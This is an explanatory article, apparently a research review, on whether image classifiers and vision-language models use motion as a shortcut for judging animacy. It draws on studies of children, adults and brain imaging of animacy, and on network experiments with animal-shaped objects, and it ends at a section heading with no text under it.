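# Do Vision Models Mistake Movement for Life? Motion and Animacy Shortcuts in Image Classifiers and Multimodal Models

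## What would it mean for a vision model to mistake movement for life?

Vision models are computer programs that take in images or video and output labels or text. They learn from large collections of examples in which, as in the world, the things that move are very often people and animals. Waves, flames, smoke and clouds also move, but are not alive. People who rely on a vision model to count animals or find a swimmer in the surf need it to distinguish movement from life.

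A model might label a video of waves breaking on a beach "animal", or answer yes when a user asks whether it shows a person, even though the video contains no people or animals. One possible reason is that the model learned from its training examples to treat movement as a sign of life.

Another explanation is the scenery. Films of beaches tend to have people in them, so sand and surf alone might prompt the label "person". *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) shows how strongly a background can affect a label. The study used clips that put a person doing one thing against the background of another, and gave the middle frame to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP chose "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time and the person's real action less than 4% of the time. A video model has static bias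 when it relies on scenes and objects visible in single frames and neglects movement. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) aims to reduce this bias. Static bias and the movement explanation would produce the same wrong label on the wave film, but they conflict, because movement cannot mislead a model that ignores it.

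We lack direct tests of the wave-and-fire error on current models, so any answer has to rely on experiments that measured something similar.

### Living, moving, acting

The word "alive" covers several properties that usually occur together. Aliveness in the strict sense is biological, so it includes plants but not fire. Agency means acting from one's own goals rather than being moved by outside forces, and *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) uses this distinction to separate animate from inanimate things. Animacy is the broad property of seeming to be a living, acting thing. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* (Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues, 2022) splits it into five dimensions, with being alive and having mobility as two separate ones.

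If we cross life with movement, we get four kinds of case.

| | Moving | Still |
|---|---|---|
| **Living** | a running dog | a potted plant |
| **Non-living** | a wave, a fire | a chair |

A model that relies on movement classifies the dog and the chair correctly, but it labels the wave alive and the plant not alive. The plant error is useful to look for because a model that labels too many things alive would also get the wave wrong, but it would get the plant right.

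Treating movement as a sign of life often works because the common cases are like the dog, which lives and moves, or the chair, which does neither. For *THINGSplus*, a set of ratings for a large picture database, online workers judged 1,854 kinds of object separately on whether each is "something that lives" and "something that moves". Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, compared such ratings across 15 properties and found that animacy was most closely associated with naturalness, agency and the ability to move. Of these three properties, a wave has naturalness and movement, while a lorry has only movement. If a model called waves alive but not lorries, naturalness would explain its answers at least as well as motion.

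### What the models take in and put out

An image classifier takes one picture, scores every label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. It cannot output "none of these" unless the list includes that option, and lists lack labels for some moving non-living things. *THINGSplus* sorted its objects into 53 broad categories such as animal, plant and vehicle, but 406 objects, including fire, fitted none of them. A classifier limited to those 53 labels would have to give a flame a wrong label, whatever it had learned about movement.

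A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input. Some, like CLIP, only score how well a caption fits a picture. Others answer questions in sentences, so the user's wording is part of the input. The question "What is in this picture?" allows the answer "waves", but "Which animal is this?" calls for the name of an animal.

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how a video-language model does the same with video in three stages. A vision encoder turns sampled frames into lists of numbers, usually called features. A projector converts these into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model combines them with the user's question to write an answer. Compression along the way reduces computation but can lose brief events and small objects, as Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Reading, Writing, Sharing,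 and Interacting with the World through Video*.

The encoder receives a video as a series of still frames, which can be far apart in time. *Molmo2* (2026) describes an open model that normally takes at most 128 frames, spread evenly over videos too long to sample fully. For an hour of sea, that is one frame every 28 seconds, so a wave can break and drain away between frames. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that encodes each sampled frame as a separate picture, with its time given as text. No single frame's features then contain movement, so the language model has to infer it by comparing frames. Playing the wave film backwards would make the encoder produce the same features in reverse order.

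### How a rule can score well and still be wrong

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because two things occur together there, and fails when they don't. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of the idea. In one of its examples, which is close to the wave film, a network might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep because sheep and grass often appear together in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

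Ordinary testing misses this shortcut because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so features that occur together in the training set also occur together in the test set.

Suppose a model uses the rule "it moves, so it is alive", and its training set has 1,000 clips, 500 of animals and 500 of non-living things. Movement appears in 450 of the animal clips and 50 of the non-living clips.

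| Clips (invented example) | Number | Label under the rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, moving | 450 | alive | 450 |
| Animal, still | 50 | not alive | 0 |
| Non-living, moving | 50 | alive | 0 |
| Non-living, still | 450 | not alive | 450 |

The rule scores 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but it scores 0% on moving non-living things and 0% on still animals (which stand in here for the plant in the four-cell table). Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-living items that a model calls alive, is only 10% (50 out of 500) across all the non-living clips, but 100% among the moving ones. On a test with equal numbers in all four groups, the rule would score 50% overall, the same as chance.

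A real model probably wouldn't follow such a crude rule, since using fur, legs and eyes would raise its accuracy above 90%. But it might still use movement as one clue among several. With the same invented numbers, movement appears in 90% of animal clips and 10% of non-living ones, so it multiplies the odds of "animal" by nine, assuming appearance and movement are independent within each class. If a wave's appearance puts the odds of an animal at 1 to 100, movement raises them to 9 to 100, and the model still classifies it correctly. If the appearance of drifting smoke at dusk puts the odds at 1 to 3, movement raises them to 3 to 1, and the model misclassifies the smoke as an animal. This shortcut would therefore cause few errors on clear footage and more on murky, distant or small images, where appearance is weaker evidence.

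Trained networks do seem to behave in this partial way. Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. In its training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that networks with ordinary training are about 98% accurate when the four combinations of bird and background are weighted by their training proportions, 88% when they are weighted equally, and 71% on the worst combination. The networks learned something about birds but also relied on the background.

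Larger models trained on far more varied data still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association from real questions about pictures and tested 15 vision-language models on them. No model got more than 37.9% of the original questions right, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The collection began with questions that one of those models, GPT-4o, had already got wrong, so the results are good evidence that shortcuts exist in such models, but not of how common they are. There is also no full list of these shortcuts. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a method for finding unexpected associations, because testers do not know in advance which ones a given model has learned.

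### A photograph holds no motion

Motion is a change of position over time, so a single photograph can only imply it. *Can your eyes taste freshness?*, a study of juice packaging, explains implied motion as movement that a viewer infers from a still picture, such as splashing or pouring. People make this inference easily. *An Event-Related Potential Study of the Neural Response to Inferred Motion* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2019) starts from earlier findings that photographs of moving things can activate the part of the visual cortex that responds to real motion.

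Networks can make a similar inference. *Im2Flow* (2017) presents a network that learned from unlabelled videos how things tend to move, and then produced a map of the likely next movement from a single still image. A photograph therefore contains information about movement that a model can use. But this network was built and trained to predict movement, so the result does not show whether an ordinary image classifier uses that information.

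The capacity for movement, meaning whether a kind of thing can move at all, is separate from implied motion. A parked car has this capacity, but a photograph of it implies no motion. A photograph of a wave curling over shows something that can move and also implies motion.

A photograph contains no motion, so an image classifier that labels a photograph of surf "animal" must be reacting to something else. It could be reacting to implied motion, to the appearance of the kinds of things that move, or to something unrelated to movement, such as foam that resembles white fur. A model given film could also be reacting to real motion, provided that the sampled frames preserve it.

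### Three claims that are easily run together

"The model mistakes movement for life" packs three claims into one:

- The model detects motion.
- The model has an internal category of living things.
- The model uses the motion to decide whether something belongs in that category.

Each could be true without the next, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

The most direct evidence is for motion detection, at least in simple cases. *Beyond Screenshots* (2026) tested whether nine vision-language models could name basic animation effects on a screen, such as moving, rotating and fading. Five named every effect correctly. Others made mistakes on moving, the simplest effect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash sometimes mistook a moving object for a fading one.

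A model can fail to report the direction of motion even when its vision encoder captures it. Lee and colleagues showed models a single object travelling left, right, up or down. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the output of one model's vision encoder, and the probe recovered the direction 99.8% of the time. The full model, asked to pick the direction from four options, was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The movement rule, however, requires only detecting that something is moving, which a model could do while getting every direction wrong.

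An internal category of living things is harder to establish. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four language models predict whether an unfinished sentence should continue with an animate or an inanimate thing. It partly located this ability in particular circuits, which are groups of connected components inside a model, but found no single circuit that served equally well across models and versions of the task. Since a vision-language model contains a language model, it may well have a similar category available when it answers questions about pictures, but this is a guess, because the tests used only text. The category might also be narrower than life. For example, a model could reliably group things that look like animals but have no category that includes both a fern and a fox.

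The shortcut is the use of movement to classify something as alive. To test for it, researchers have to change the movement in a video while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. It isn't enough to show that a probe can read a motion signal in the model and that the model has a category for living things, because the model's answers may not depend on that signal.

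Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, made this kind of comparison for speed. They joined a video encoder to a language model and trained the combined model on the usual captions and questions. A probe on the encoder's features answered three-way speed questions correctly 87% of the time, but the model's own answers were at chance. In 89% of cases, the model gave the same answer to a clip and to a copy with altered timing. If a model were that insensitive to whether anything moves, it would give the same label to the wave film and to a frozen frame from it, and motion could not explain a wrong label. But the insensitivity came from the training. When Kim and colleagues added examples whose answers depended on the change in the clip, accuracy on the speed questions rose to 93%. Models trained that way have learned to use movement in their answers, which makes it easier for them to learn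 a rule tying movement to life.

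## Do people take moving non-living things for living ones?

Psychologists have studied a human version of the wave-and-fire error for about a century, starting with children. By 1930, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had interviewed children aged 8 to 10, many of whom said that clouds do things on purpose, that the moon is aware of its path and that pricking a rock with a pin hurts it. Later researchers repeated the interviews and got similar answers.

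Gelman, Spelke and Meck (1983), in *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects*, describe Piaget's proposal that children first treat every object as animate, then only objects that do something, then only objects that move, and finally only objects that move on their own. Piaget thought children did not reach this last stage until about age 12. Even the last rule can wrongly include rivers and clouds, because nothing visible pushes them. The Association for Psychological Science, in *What Does it Mean to be Alive?*, gives clouds and bikes as examples of things that children call alive, and notes that even 10-year-olds have difficulty deciding what counts as living.

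### What preschoolers know

Gelman and colleagues accepted that children give these answers but doubted that the answers show what children believe. Interviewers had asked about the moon, the sun, rivers and the wind, which small children know little about and which move without an apparent cause. Many of the questions were about thinking and feeling, which small children also know little about. The wording was also odd. Asking whether the sun knows where it is going presupposes that the sun can know things, so a child might take the question as an invitation to play.

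The researchers asked eight three-year-olds and eight four-year-olds about a person, a doll and a rock. They asked whether each one could run, see, eat, feel sad or talk to the child, whether it had feet, and whether the child could talk to it. The children made almost no mistakes about people and rocks. Dolls were a little harder. On questions about dolls' feelings and thoughts, the three-year-olds were right 71% of the time and the four-year-olds 86%. The children might have been saying no to everything about rocks, so the researchers later added questions about rocks whose right answer was yes. All six three-year-olds who took part agreed that you can hammer with a rock.

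These results count against Piaget's first stage, in which everything is animate, but they are much weaker evidence about how children judge moving non-living things such as rivers and the moon. Rocks and dolls stay still, so a child who used movement as the test of life would have got both right. Some of the children's explanations suggest such a test. Every three-year-old mentioned that a doll cannot move on its own, and when the interviewer asked one four-year-old what being alive means, the child answered "to move and do things". Gelman and colleagues concluded that children can sort objects by self-movement years earlier than Piaget had thought.

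### Adults in a hurry

Adults know that rivers are not alive. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, tested whether the childhood pattern persists despite that knowledge. They showed undergraduates a long list of words in quick succession and measured how fast and how accurately the students classified each as living or non-living. The words named plants, animals and four kinds of non-living things. Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology* gives an example of each non-living kind: brooms (manufactured and still), boulders (natural and still), trucks (manufactured and moving) and rivers (natural and moving).

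The students were slower and less accurate on plants than on animals. Among non-living things, they had more trouble with natural things than with manufactured ones, and more with moving things than with still ones. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill then gave the task to biology professors at Yale and Johns Hopkins, who had taught for about 25 years on average. The gap between plants and animals was smaller for the professors but did not disappear. On non-living things, the professors' results did not differ from the students'. Perhaps biologists get much more practice in thinking of plants as alive than in thinking of rivers as not alive.

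In *Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?*, Goldberg (2001) ran three experiments with about 30 undergraduates in each. Participants judged as quickly as they could whether a word named a living thing.

| Harder words | Easier words | Slower by | Less accurate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud, car | bed, coat | about 20 ms | more than 4% |
| tulip, elm | robin, tiger | more than 50 ms | almost 10% |
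| ocean, blizzard | napkin, desk | about 50 ms | more than 12% |

Nobody would notice fifty milliseconds in conversation, but the loss of accuracy is more substantial, at roughly one extra mistake for every eight words like "ocean".

Movement can't fully explain those mistakes, because an ocean is natural as well as moving, while a napkin is neither. In the same experiment, students also had some difficulty with mountains and pebbles, which are natural but don't move, and with yachts and aeroplanes, which move but are manufactured. Each property seems to make it a little harder to classify something as not alive, and the combination has the largest reported effect.

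Rissman and Liu (2025), in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, found a similar effect when comparing natural and manufactured things. Their 169 American participants were slower and less accurate on natural non-living things, which included both caves and oceans, than on manufactured things such as slippers and bicycles. The participants took the test twice, and the size of a person's gap in the first session strongly predicted its size in the second (a correlation of 0.84). Some people are therefore reliably more prone to this confusion than others, which random slips alone would not easily explain.

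Gelman's complaint about unfamiliar objects applies to adults too. Shatek and Carlson (2024), in *The influence of movement on perceptions of aliveness*, ran four experiments based on Goldberg and Thompson-Schill's task and again found that people had more difficulty with plants and moving natural things. They also found that the plants and natural things in the original word lists were less familiar than the other items and harder to visualise. People may hesitate over a word like "blizzard" partly because it takes time to think of one. Goldberg had matched the lists in the 2001 study for word frequency and length, but this only reduces the problem, because a common word can still name something that is hard to picture.

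The participants in these tests read words and saw nothing move, so whatever slowed them down came from what they knew about oceans and cars. The tests therefore concern capacity for movement rather than motion itself. Real motion can also have strong effects, as when people see simple geometric shapes as agents because of how the shapes move about a screen.

### Movement in the brain's response to still pictures

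A picture is closer than a word to what a vision model receives. In *Understanding object categorisation through development*, Shatek (2023) had adults classify words and images as living or non-living, and found that plants and moving natural things were harder to classify than other items. Shatek also used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp and shows when the brain responds. The patterns of activity first reflected how fast a thing can move, and later more abstract properties such as how independent its movement is.

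Movement and life are hard to separate in brain recordings because most studies of movement have used things that are also animate. *Capacity for movement is an organisational principle in object representations* (Shatek, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) included plants, which are alive but don't move around, and waves, which move but aren't alive. Participants looked at still images of natural and artificial things while the researchers recorded their EEG. Capacity for movement explained differences in brain activity that neither aliveness nor other properties, such as real-world size, could account for. It also affected which objects people judged to be similar.

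So the human brain registers that a wave is the kind of thing that moves, even in a still photograph. This could help explain the errors in the sorting task, but it does not prove that the movement signal causes them, because a person could register that waves move without ever mistaking them for living things.

### Taking animacy apart

Movement is only one of the properties that living things tend to share. Jozwik and colleagues set out to measure which of five dimensions of animacy matter in the brain and in people's judgements. The dimensions are being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, being mobile and being unpredictable. A cow-shaped mug looks like an animal but has none of the other four. A wave moves and is hard to predict, but it isn't alive, doesn't look like an animal and has no goals.

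In an ordinary collection of pictures, the five dimensions rise and fall together. If a brain region responds to a dog and not to a chair, it could be responding to any of them. The researchers needed pictures in which the dimensions came apart, and they found them in four steps:

1. Eleven people received a grid of all 32 possible combinations of the five properties (each either present or absent) and wrote down things that fitted. They filled 29 of the 32 and came up with 100 kinds of thing.
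2. The researchers found three pictures of each kind, 300 in total.
3. Another 26 people rated every picture on each dimension, from −10 to +10.
4. A genetic algorithm chose 128 of the pictures. This is a search method modelled on natural selection: it produces many candidate sets, favours the ones that score best, and repeats the process, here for 10,000 generations. The best set was the one with the lowest maximum correlation between any two dimensions.

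When the researchers picked 128 pictures at random, the highest correlation between two dimensions was 0.64, which means the two shared about 41% of their variation. In the set that the algorithm found, the highest correlation was 0.36, or about 13% shared variation. The final set included water, air, fire and smoke, along with plants, robots, toys, vehicles, human organs and shadows.

Nineteen new participants then saw each picture for half a second at a time, 30 times during EEG and about 11 times in an fMRI scanner, which locates brain activity by tracking changes in blood flow. Afterwards they arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity, and finally they rated them on the five dimensions. This order kept them from knowing what the study was about while the researchers recorded their brain activity.

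To connect the ratings with the brain, Jozwik and colleagues compared pictures in pairs. With 128 pictures there are 8,128 pairs. For each pair they calculated how different the two brain responses were and how different the two ratings were on a given dimension. If pairs with similar ratings for mobility also tend to produce similar brain responses, then mobility explains some of the variation in the brain. Because the dimensions still overlapped a little, the researchers also calculated what each one explained alone. They fitted a model with all five dimensions, fitted it again with one left out, and took the difference:

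unique variance of a dimension = variance explained by all five − variance explained by the other four

Being alive explained no significant variance in the fMRI responses. Mobility and unpredictability explained some variance even in the earliest stages of visual processing, and agency explained more in the later stages. In the EEG, unpredictability had an advantage over most other dimensions about 0.1 seconds after the picture appeared, and looking like an animal had one at about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Looking like an animal was the only dimension that explained unique variance in the EEG.

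People's deliberate judgements were quite different. When participants rated how "animate" each thing was, being alive and having agency mattered most. Being alive also accounted for about half of the explainable variation in how they arranged the pictures by similarity, even though nobody had mentioned life to them yet.

Jozwik and colleagues favour the interpretation that the visual system detects more accessible properties that usually go with life, such as movement or an animal's shape, and that slower reasoning elsewhere determines whether a thing is alive. This would fit the sorting experiments well, because a wave would trigger some of the early signals and a person in a hurry would sometimes answer before the reasoning finished. Relying on these properties is similar to a shortcut in a model, except that people have a second process that usually corrects the first.

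A non-significant result from 19 people does not prove that the brain's visual areas carry no information about life. Being alive was still correlated with agency in the chosen pictures, so some of what aliveness explained may have been attributed to agency. The algorithm was also designed to fill the set with borderline cases. Jozwik and colleagues predict that being alive would explain a good deal of brain activity with ordinary pictures, where it correlates with the other four properties. They also suggest using videos in future, since still pictures may convey mobility poorly.

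### The same image, turned round

Jozwik and colleagues found that the five dimensions still explained additional variance in people's similarity judgements when they added the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, as a stand-in for simple visual features. They checked this because animals tend to have curved outlines and particular textures, so a response to "looking like an animal" might be a response to curves.

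Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, went further by using the same picture for an animal and an object. They used an image generator to make visual anagrams, which look like one thing one way up and another when turned. One picture looks like a dog in one orientation and a boot in another. The other five pair a duck with an aeroplane, an elephant with a sofa, a sheep with a car, a rabbit with a pair of shoes, and a horse with a boat. Each picture has exactly the same pixels in both orientations, so the curves, textures and brightness are also the same.

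In the first of eight experiments, people saw five of these objects for one second, waited three seconds, and then had to spot which one had changed. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when an animate object was replaced by an inanimate one, or the reverse (a rabbit replaced by a boot), than when the replacement was in the same category (a rabbit replaced by a dog). In another task, people looked for a target among six objects. They found an animal among inanimate objects, or an inanimate object among animals, about 110 milliseconds faster than a target in the same category as the other objects, though nobody had told them to pay attention to animacy.

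Turning a picture changes some things, such as whether the shape is tall or wide. Boger and Firestone therefore reran a search task with 145 people and added trials with silhouettes of the same objects, which keep the proportions but are not recognisable. The advantage was 76 milliseconds for the anagrams and 2 milliseconds for the silhouettes, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a final experiment, they replaced the pictures with written words on half the trials, and the words gave no advantage either.

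Boger and Firestone published the paper in the journal *eLife* with its reviews. The reviewers praised the method but raised doubts about the conclusion. The editors wrote of the earlier version that the claim about animacy "should be tempered", because the arrangement of an object's parts, the mix of categories in a display or broader differences in meaning might also contribute to the effect. One reviewer noted that people could have learned the pairs during the task, since there were only six. The researchers replied that the effect was present, at least marginally, in the early trials of five of the six experiments they checked. They had run the experiment with words to answer another reviewer's question.

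Boger and Firestone accept the objection that matters most for waves, which is that their results might reflect naturalness, because every animal in the set is natural and every inanimate object is manufactured. They propose testing natural but inanimate things, such as rocks and lakes. Naturalness would be the better explanation if the results for a lake resembled those for the dog, and animacy would be if they resembled those for the boot. Capacity for movement looks like a weaker explanation, since the inanimate group includes the aeroplane, the car and the boat, which all move, though the published comparisons do not separate them from the sofa and the shoes. A breaking wave would be a useful addition to the proposed test because it is natural, moving and inanimate.

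### A slip or a belief?

People can hesitate over the word "river" without believing that a river is alive. Jozwik and colleagues' ratings show this most clearly, because participants placed each picture on a scale and did not have to sort it quickly. Participants rated forces of nature, along with humans, among the most unpredictable things in the set. But only three of the 128 pictures had a positive average rating for agency, and all three showed humans (two adults and a foetus late in pregnancy). No picture of fire, water, smoke or a robot had a positive average, although participants disagreed about robots more than about most things.

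The number is low partly because the algorithm selected few typical animals, which might have scored well on agency. A few participants may also have seen intention in a fire without it showing in the average. Still, if participants had generally thought of waves and flames as agents, the average rating would have been above zero, and it was not. When they arranged the pictures by similarity, they put volcanoes near waves, and cars near comets, clouds and dominoes. The human figures formed a separate group, close to a realistic humanoid robot. Movement and unpredictability affected which pictures people judged similar, but did not lead them to place the waves among the humans.

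One belief did persist without time pressure in Shatek and Carlson's study, where participants thought that moving natural things can move without outside intervention. This is roughly the self-movement rule that Piaget placed at the end of childhood, and it might explain why people find clouds harder to classify than lorries, which have drivers. But a person can think that a cloud moves unaided without thinking that it is alive or has a goal.

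Harvard Magazine describes sorting tasks in which healthy adults aged 65 to 81 often judged aeroplanes, watches and bicycles to be alive because they moved. The article does not mention time pressure, and the objects are familiar and manufactured, so there is no obvious reason to blame the errors on haste or on the objects being unfamiliar or natural. If the finding holds generally, the knowledge that normally stops people from treating movement as a sign of life can weaken with age, while the tendency to do so remains.

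Most younger adults, then, are slower and make more mistakes about moving non-living things when they have to decide quickly, and the naturalness and unfamiliarity of those things probably cause part of this effect. The experiments give no sign that these adults have a settled belief that fire is an agent. Comparisons with models should take the time pressure into account. A student might make the same mistake with a rapidly presented word as an image classifier that labels a clear photograph of surf "animal", but would be very unlikely to make it with time to look at the photograph.

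## Do image classifiers separate living from non-living things, and which way do they err?

Most image classifiers learn narrow labels, such as breeds of dog and kinds of kitchenware, without being told which labels refer to living things. A classifier may still respond differently to animals and objects. If it does, researchers can test whether it groups borderline things with the animals or with the objects.

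The best evidence comes from zoomorphic objects, meaning objects made to look like animals, such as cuddly toys. Because a toy dog has the shape of an animal but does not move by itself, tests with toys can show whether classifiers tend to attribute too much life to things or too little. They cannot show how classifiers respond to movement, including the movement of things without an animal shape, such as waves.

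### Turning responses into distances

Representational similarity analysis is a method for finding out which pictures a network or a brain treats as alike. Jozwik and colleagues used a form of it when they compared brain responses in pairs. To apply it to a network, researchers record the network's response to each picture as a list of numbers, one for each unit in a chosen layer. They then calculate a distance for every pair of pictures:

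distance = 1 − r

Here r is the correlation between the two lists. The distance is 0 for identical patterns, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite patterns. For a brain, the numbers come from small volumes of tissue in an fMRI scan, and the rest of the method is the same.

Suppose a layer has four units and responds to three pictures like this:

| Picture (invented numbers) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
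|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog-shaped toy | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Hammer | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation is 0 between the dog and the toy, 0.6 between the toy and the hammer, and −0.8 between the dog and the hammer. Subtracting each from 1 gives the measured distances, which we can compare with the predictions of two hypotheses. A prediction of 0 means the two pictures belong together, and 1 means they don't.

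| Pair | Measured distance | Object pattern | Animal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and toy | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toy and hammer | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and hammer | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

The object pattern groups the toy with the hammer, and the animal pattern groups it with the dog. The measured distances have a correlation of 0.82 with the object pattern and 0.08 with the animal pattern, so this layer represents the toy mainly as an object.

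Both patterns put the dog far from the hammer, so only the pairs that include the toy can distinguish them. Three pairs are far too few for a real study. A set of 27 pictures gives 351 pairs, and a set of 99 gives 4,851.

The method describes how a layer arranges pictures, not which labels the classifier outputs. A toy dog could lie closer on average to hammers than to dogs and still be labeled as a dog breed, so the correlations in this kind of study are not false-alarm rates.

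### A cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy, Unlike Human Behavior*, used nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, which was the same kind of object shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The researchers gave the pictures to two image classifiers, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, and measured the responses in the last layer. They also asked people to arrange the pictures on a screen by similarity.

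| | Correlation with object pattern | Correlation with animal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| People's arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Both networks grouped the cow mug with the mug. People did so too, though their arrangements also reflected its resemblance to a cow.

The brain scans showed the opposite result. Sixteen people looked at the pictures in an fMRI scanner and answered either "does this image depict a living animal?" or "does this image look like an animal?" Responses in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a part of the visual system that helps people recognise objects, fitted the animal pattern better than the object pattern, even when participants were judging whether the thing was a living animal and the right answer for a cow mug was no. The front part of the region, but not the back, also carried some information that fitted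 the object pattern.

The networks retained some information about the animal shape, but it had little effect on the overall grouping. In the last layer of each network, a lookalike was closer to the animal it resembled than to the other animals, so the cow mug was closer to the cow than to the duck. The fit with the animal pattern also rose to about 0.2 late in each network before dropping back at the end.

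Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, used EEG to find out when the human response appears. They showed the same 27 pictures to 30 people and trained simple classifiers to identify the type of picture from the EEG. About 0.1 seconds after a picture appeared, the classifiers could distinguish lookalikes from ordinary objects almost as well as real animals from ordinary objects. Through most of the period from 0.08 to 0.27 seconds, they were much worse at distinguishing lookalikes from animals than from ordinary objects. Later, they could distinguish lookalikes from both about equally well.

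Participants nevertheless answered correctly about 93% of the time when asked whether a lookalike was a living animal. This fits the interpretation Jozwik and colleagues favour, that slower reasoning corrects the first visual response. The two classifiers lacked the early bias towards animals, so their responses to these pictures needed less correction.

### Attempts to produce the human bias in a network

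Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, examined where the difference between people and networks comes from. They took a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and retrained its last two layers on pictures of animals, ordinary objects and lookalikes, using only two labels. They trained one version to group lookalikes with animals and another to group them with objects.

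The researchers then tested the networks on 99 new pictures, 33 of each type. They ran the same test on networks that differed from AlexNet in other ways, each chosen because it might explain the human bias.

| Network | Correlation with object pattern | Correlation with animal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet with ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
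| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Retrained on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Trained on restyled pictures that favour shape | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Trained on more natural, everyday categories | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet with added feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 0.37 | 0.36 |

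Retraining AlexNet to label lookalikes as animals almost reversed its preference. The size of the change is partly due to the measurement. The retrained network had only two outputs, and the correlation between two lists of two numbers can only be 1 or −1, so every pair of pictures counts as either identical or opposite. The change was in the same direction but smaller in the layer before the output, which has many more units.

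Duyck and colleagues accept that a network that learned to label lookalikes as animals would be expected to group them with animals, but point out that it also did so with pictures it had never seen. Its distances had a correlation of 0.18 with those in the front part of the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, compared with 0.08 for ordinary AlexNet. Even the higher correlation leaves most of the variation in the brain responses unexplained.

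None of the other changes produced a preference for the animal pattern. The researchers tested whether the preference was missing because ImageNet trains models on narrow classes such as individual species, whereas people also learn the broad distinction between animals and objects. When they trained AlexNet on this distinction without showing it lookalikes, the lookalikes moved further from the animals. On a scale where the average distance between pictures is 1, their distance from animals rose from 1.18 to 1.62, and their distance from objects fell from 0.77 to 0.38. Training on faces and bodies, to which the human visual system is especially sensitive, did not produce the preference either.

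Another plausible explanation was that networks tend to classify by texture, while people rely more on shape, as Geirhos and others had found. A cow mug has the shape of a cow and the surface of a mug, so a network that relied on texture would group it with mugs. Duyck and colleagues therefore tested an AlexNet trained on a version of ImageNet restyled to make texture useless as a clue. This training reduces the share of AlexNet's decisions that follow texture from 57% to about 23%, but the network still preferred the object pattern by a wide margin.

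Training on Ecoset, whose 565 categories better reflect what matters to people in daily life, made little difference. Feedback connections, which let later layers influence earlier ones over several passes, as happens in the brain, also made little difference. Chen and colleagues' EEG results also count against the idea that feedback explains the human bias, because the bias is already strong in the earliest part of the response.

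CLIP was the only alternative model that no longer placed objects that look like animals closer to other objects than to animals. Their average distance from each group was 1.02. This might be because CLIP's training captions often use "dog" for a toy dog, but the study did not test this.

Duyck and colleagues also gave nine lookalikes to a captioning program built on CLIP. It described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, which is reasonable. Four of the nine captions made clear the object was shaped like an animal. Another said that a large owl was sitting on a table. That caption describes a non-living thing as living, which is the kind of false alarm that matters for waves. Nine pictures are too few to estimate how often this happens.

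The supplementary tests covered a network trained on faces, one trained to recognise actions in video and one trained without labels, and none had the human bias. The video network did not group still pictures of lookalikes with animals, even though it had learned from footage that showed movement. The organisers of the 2024 Brain-Score competition, which compares networks with brain data, also found the preference for objects in a diverse set of other models.

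Duyck and colleagues think the human bias most likely comes from experience with toys and similar objects. Many infants encounter toy animals before real ones and can learn to treat the toys as animals. Evolution is another possibility, because failing to notice a predator is more dangerous than being startled by a rock. The network experiments can't distinguish these explanations, since retraining could represent either individual experience or evolution. They do show that the same architecture can err in either direction, depending on the labels it is trained on.

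### Why a network that gets the mug right could get the wave wrong

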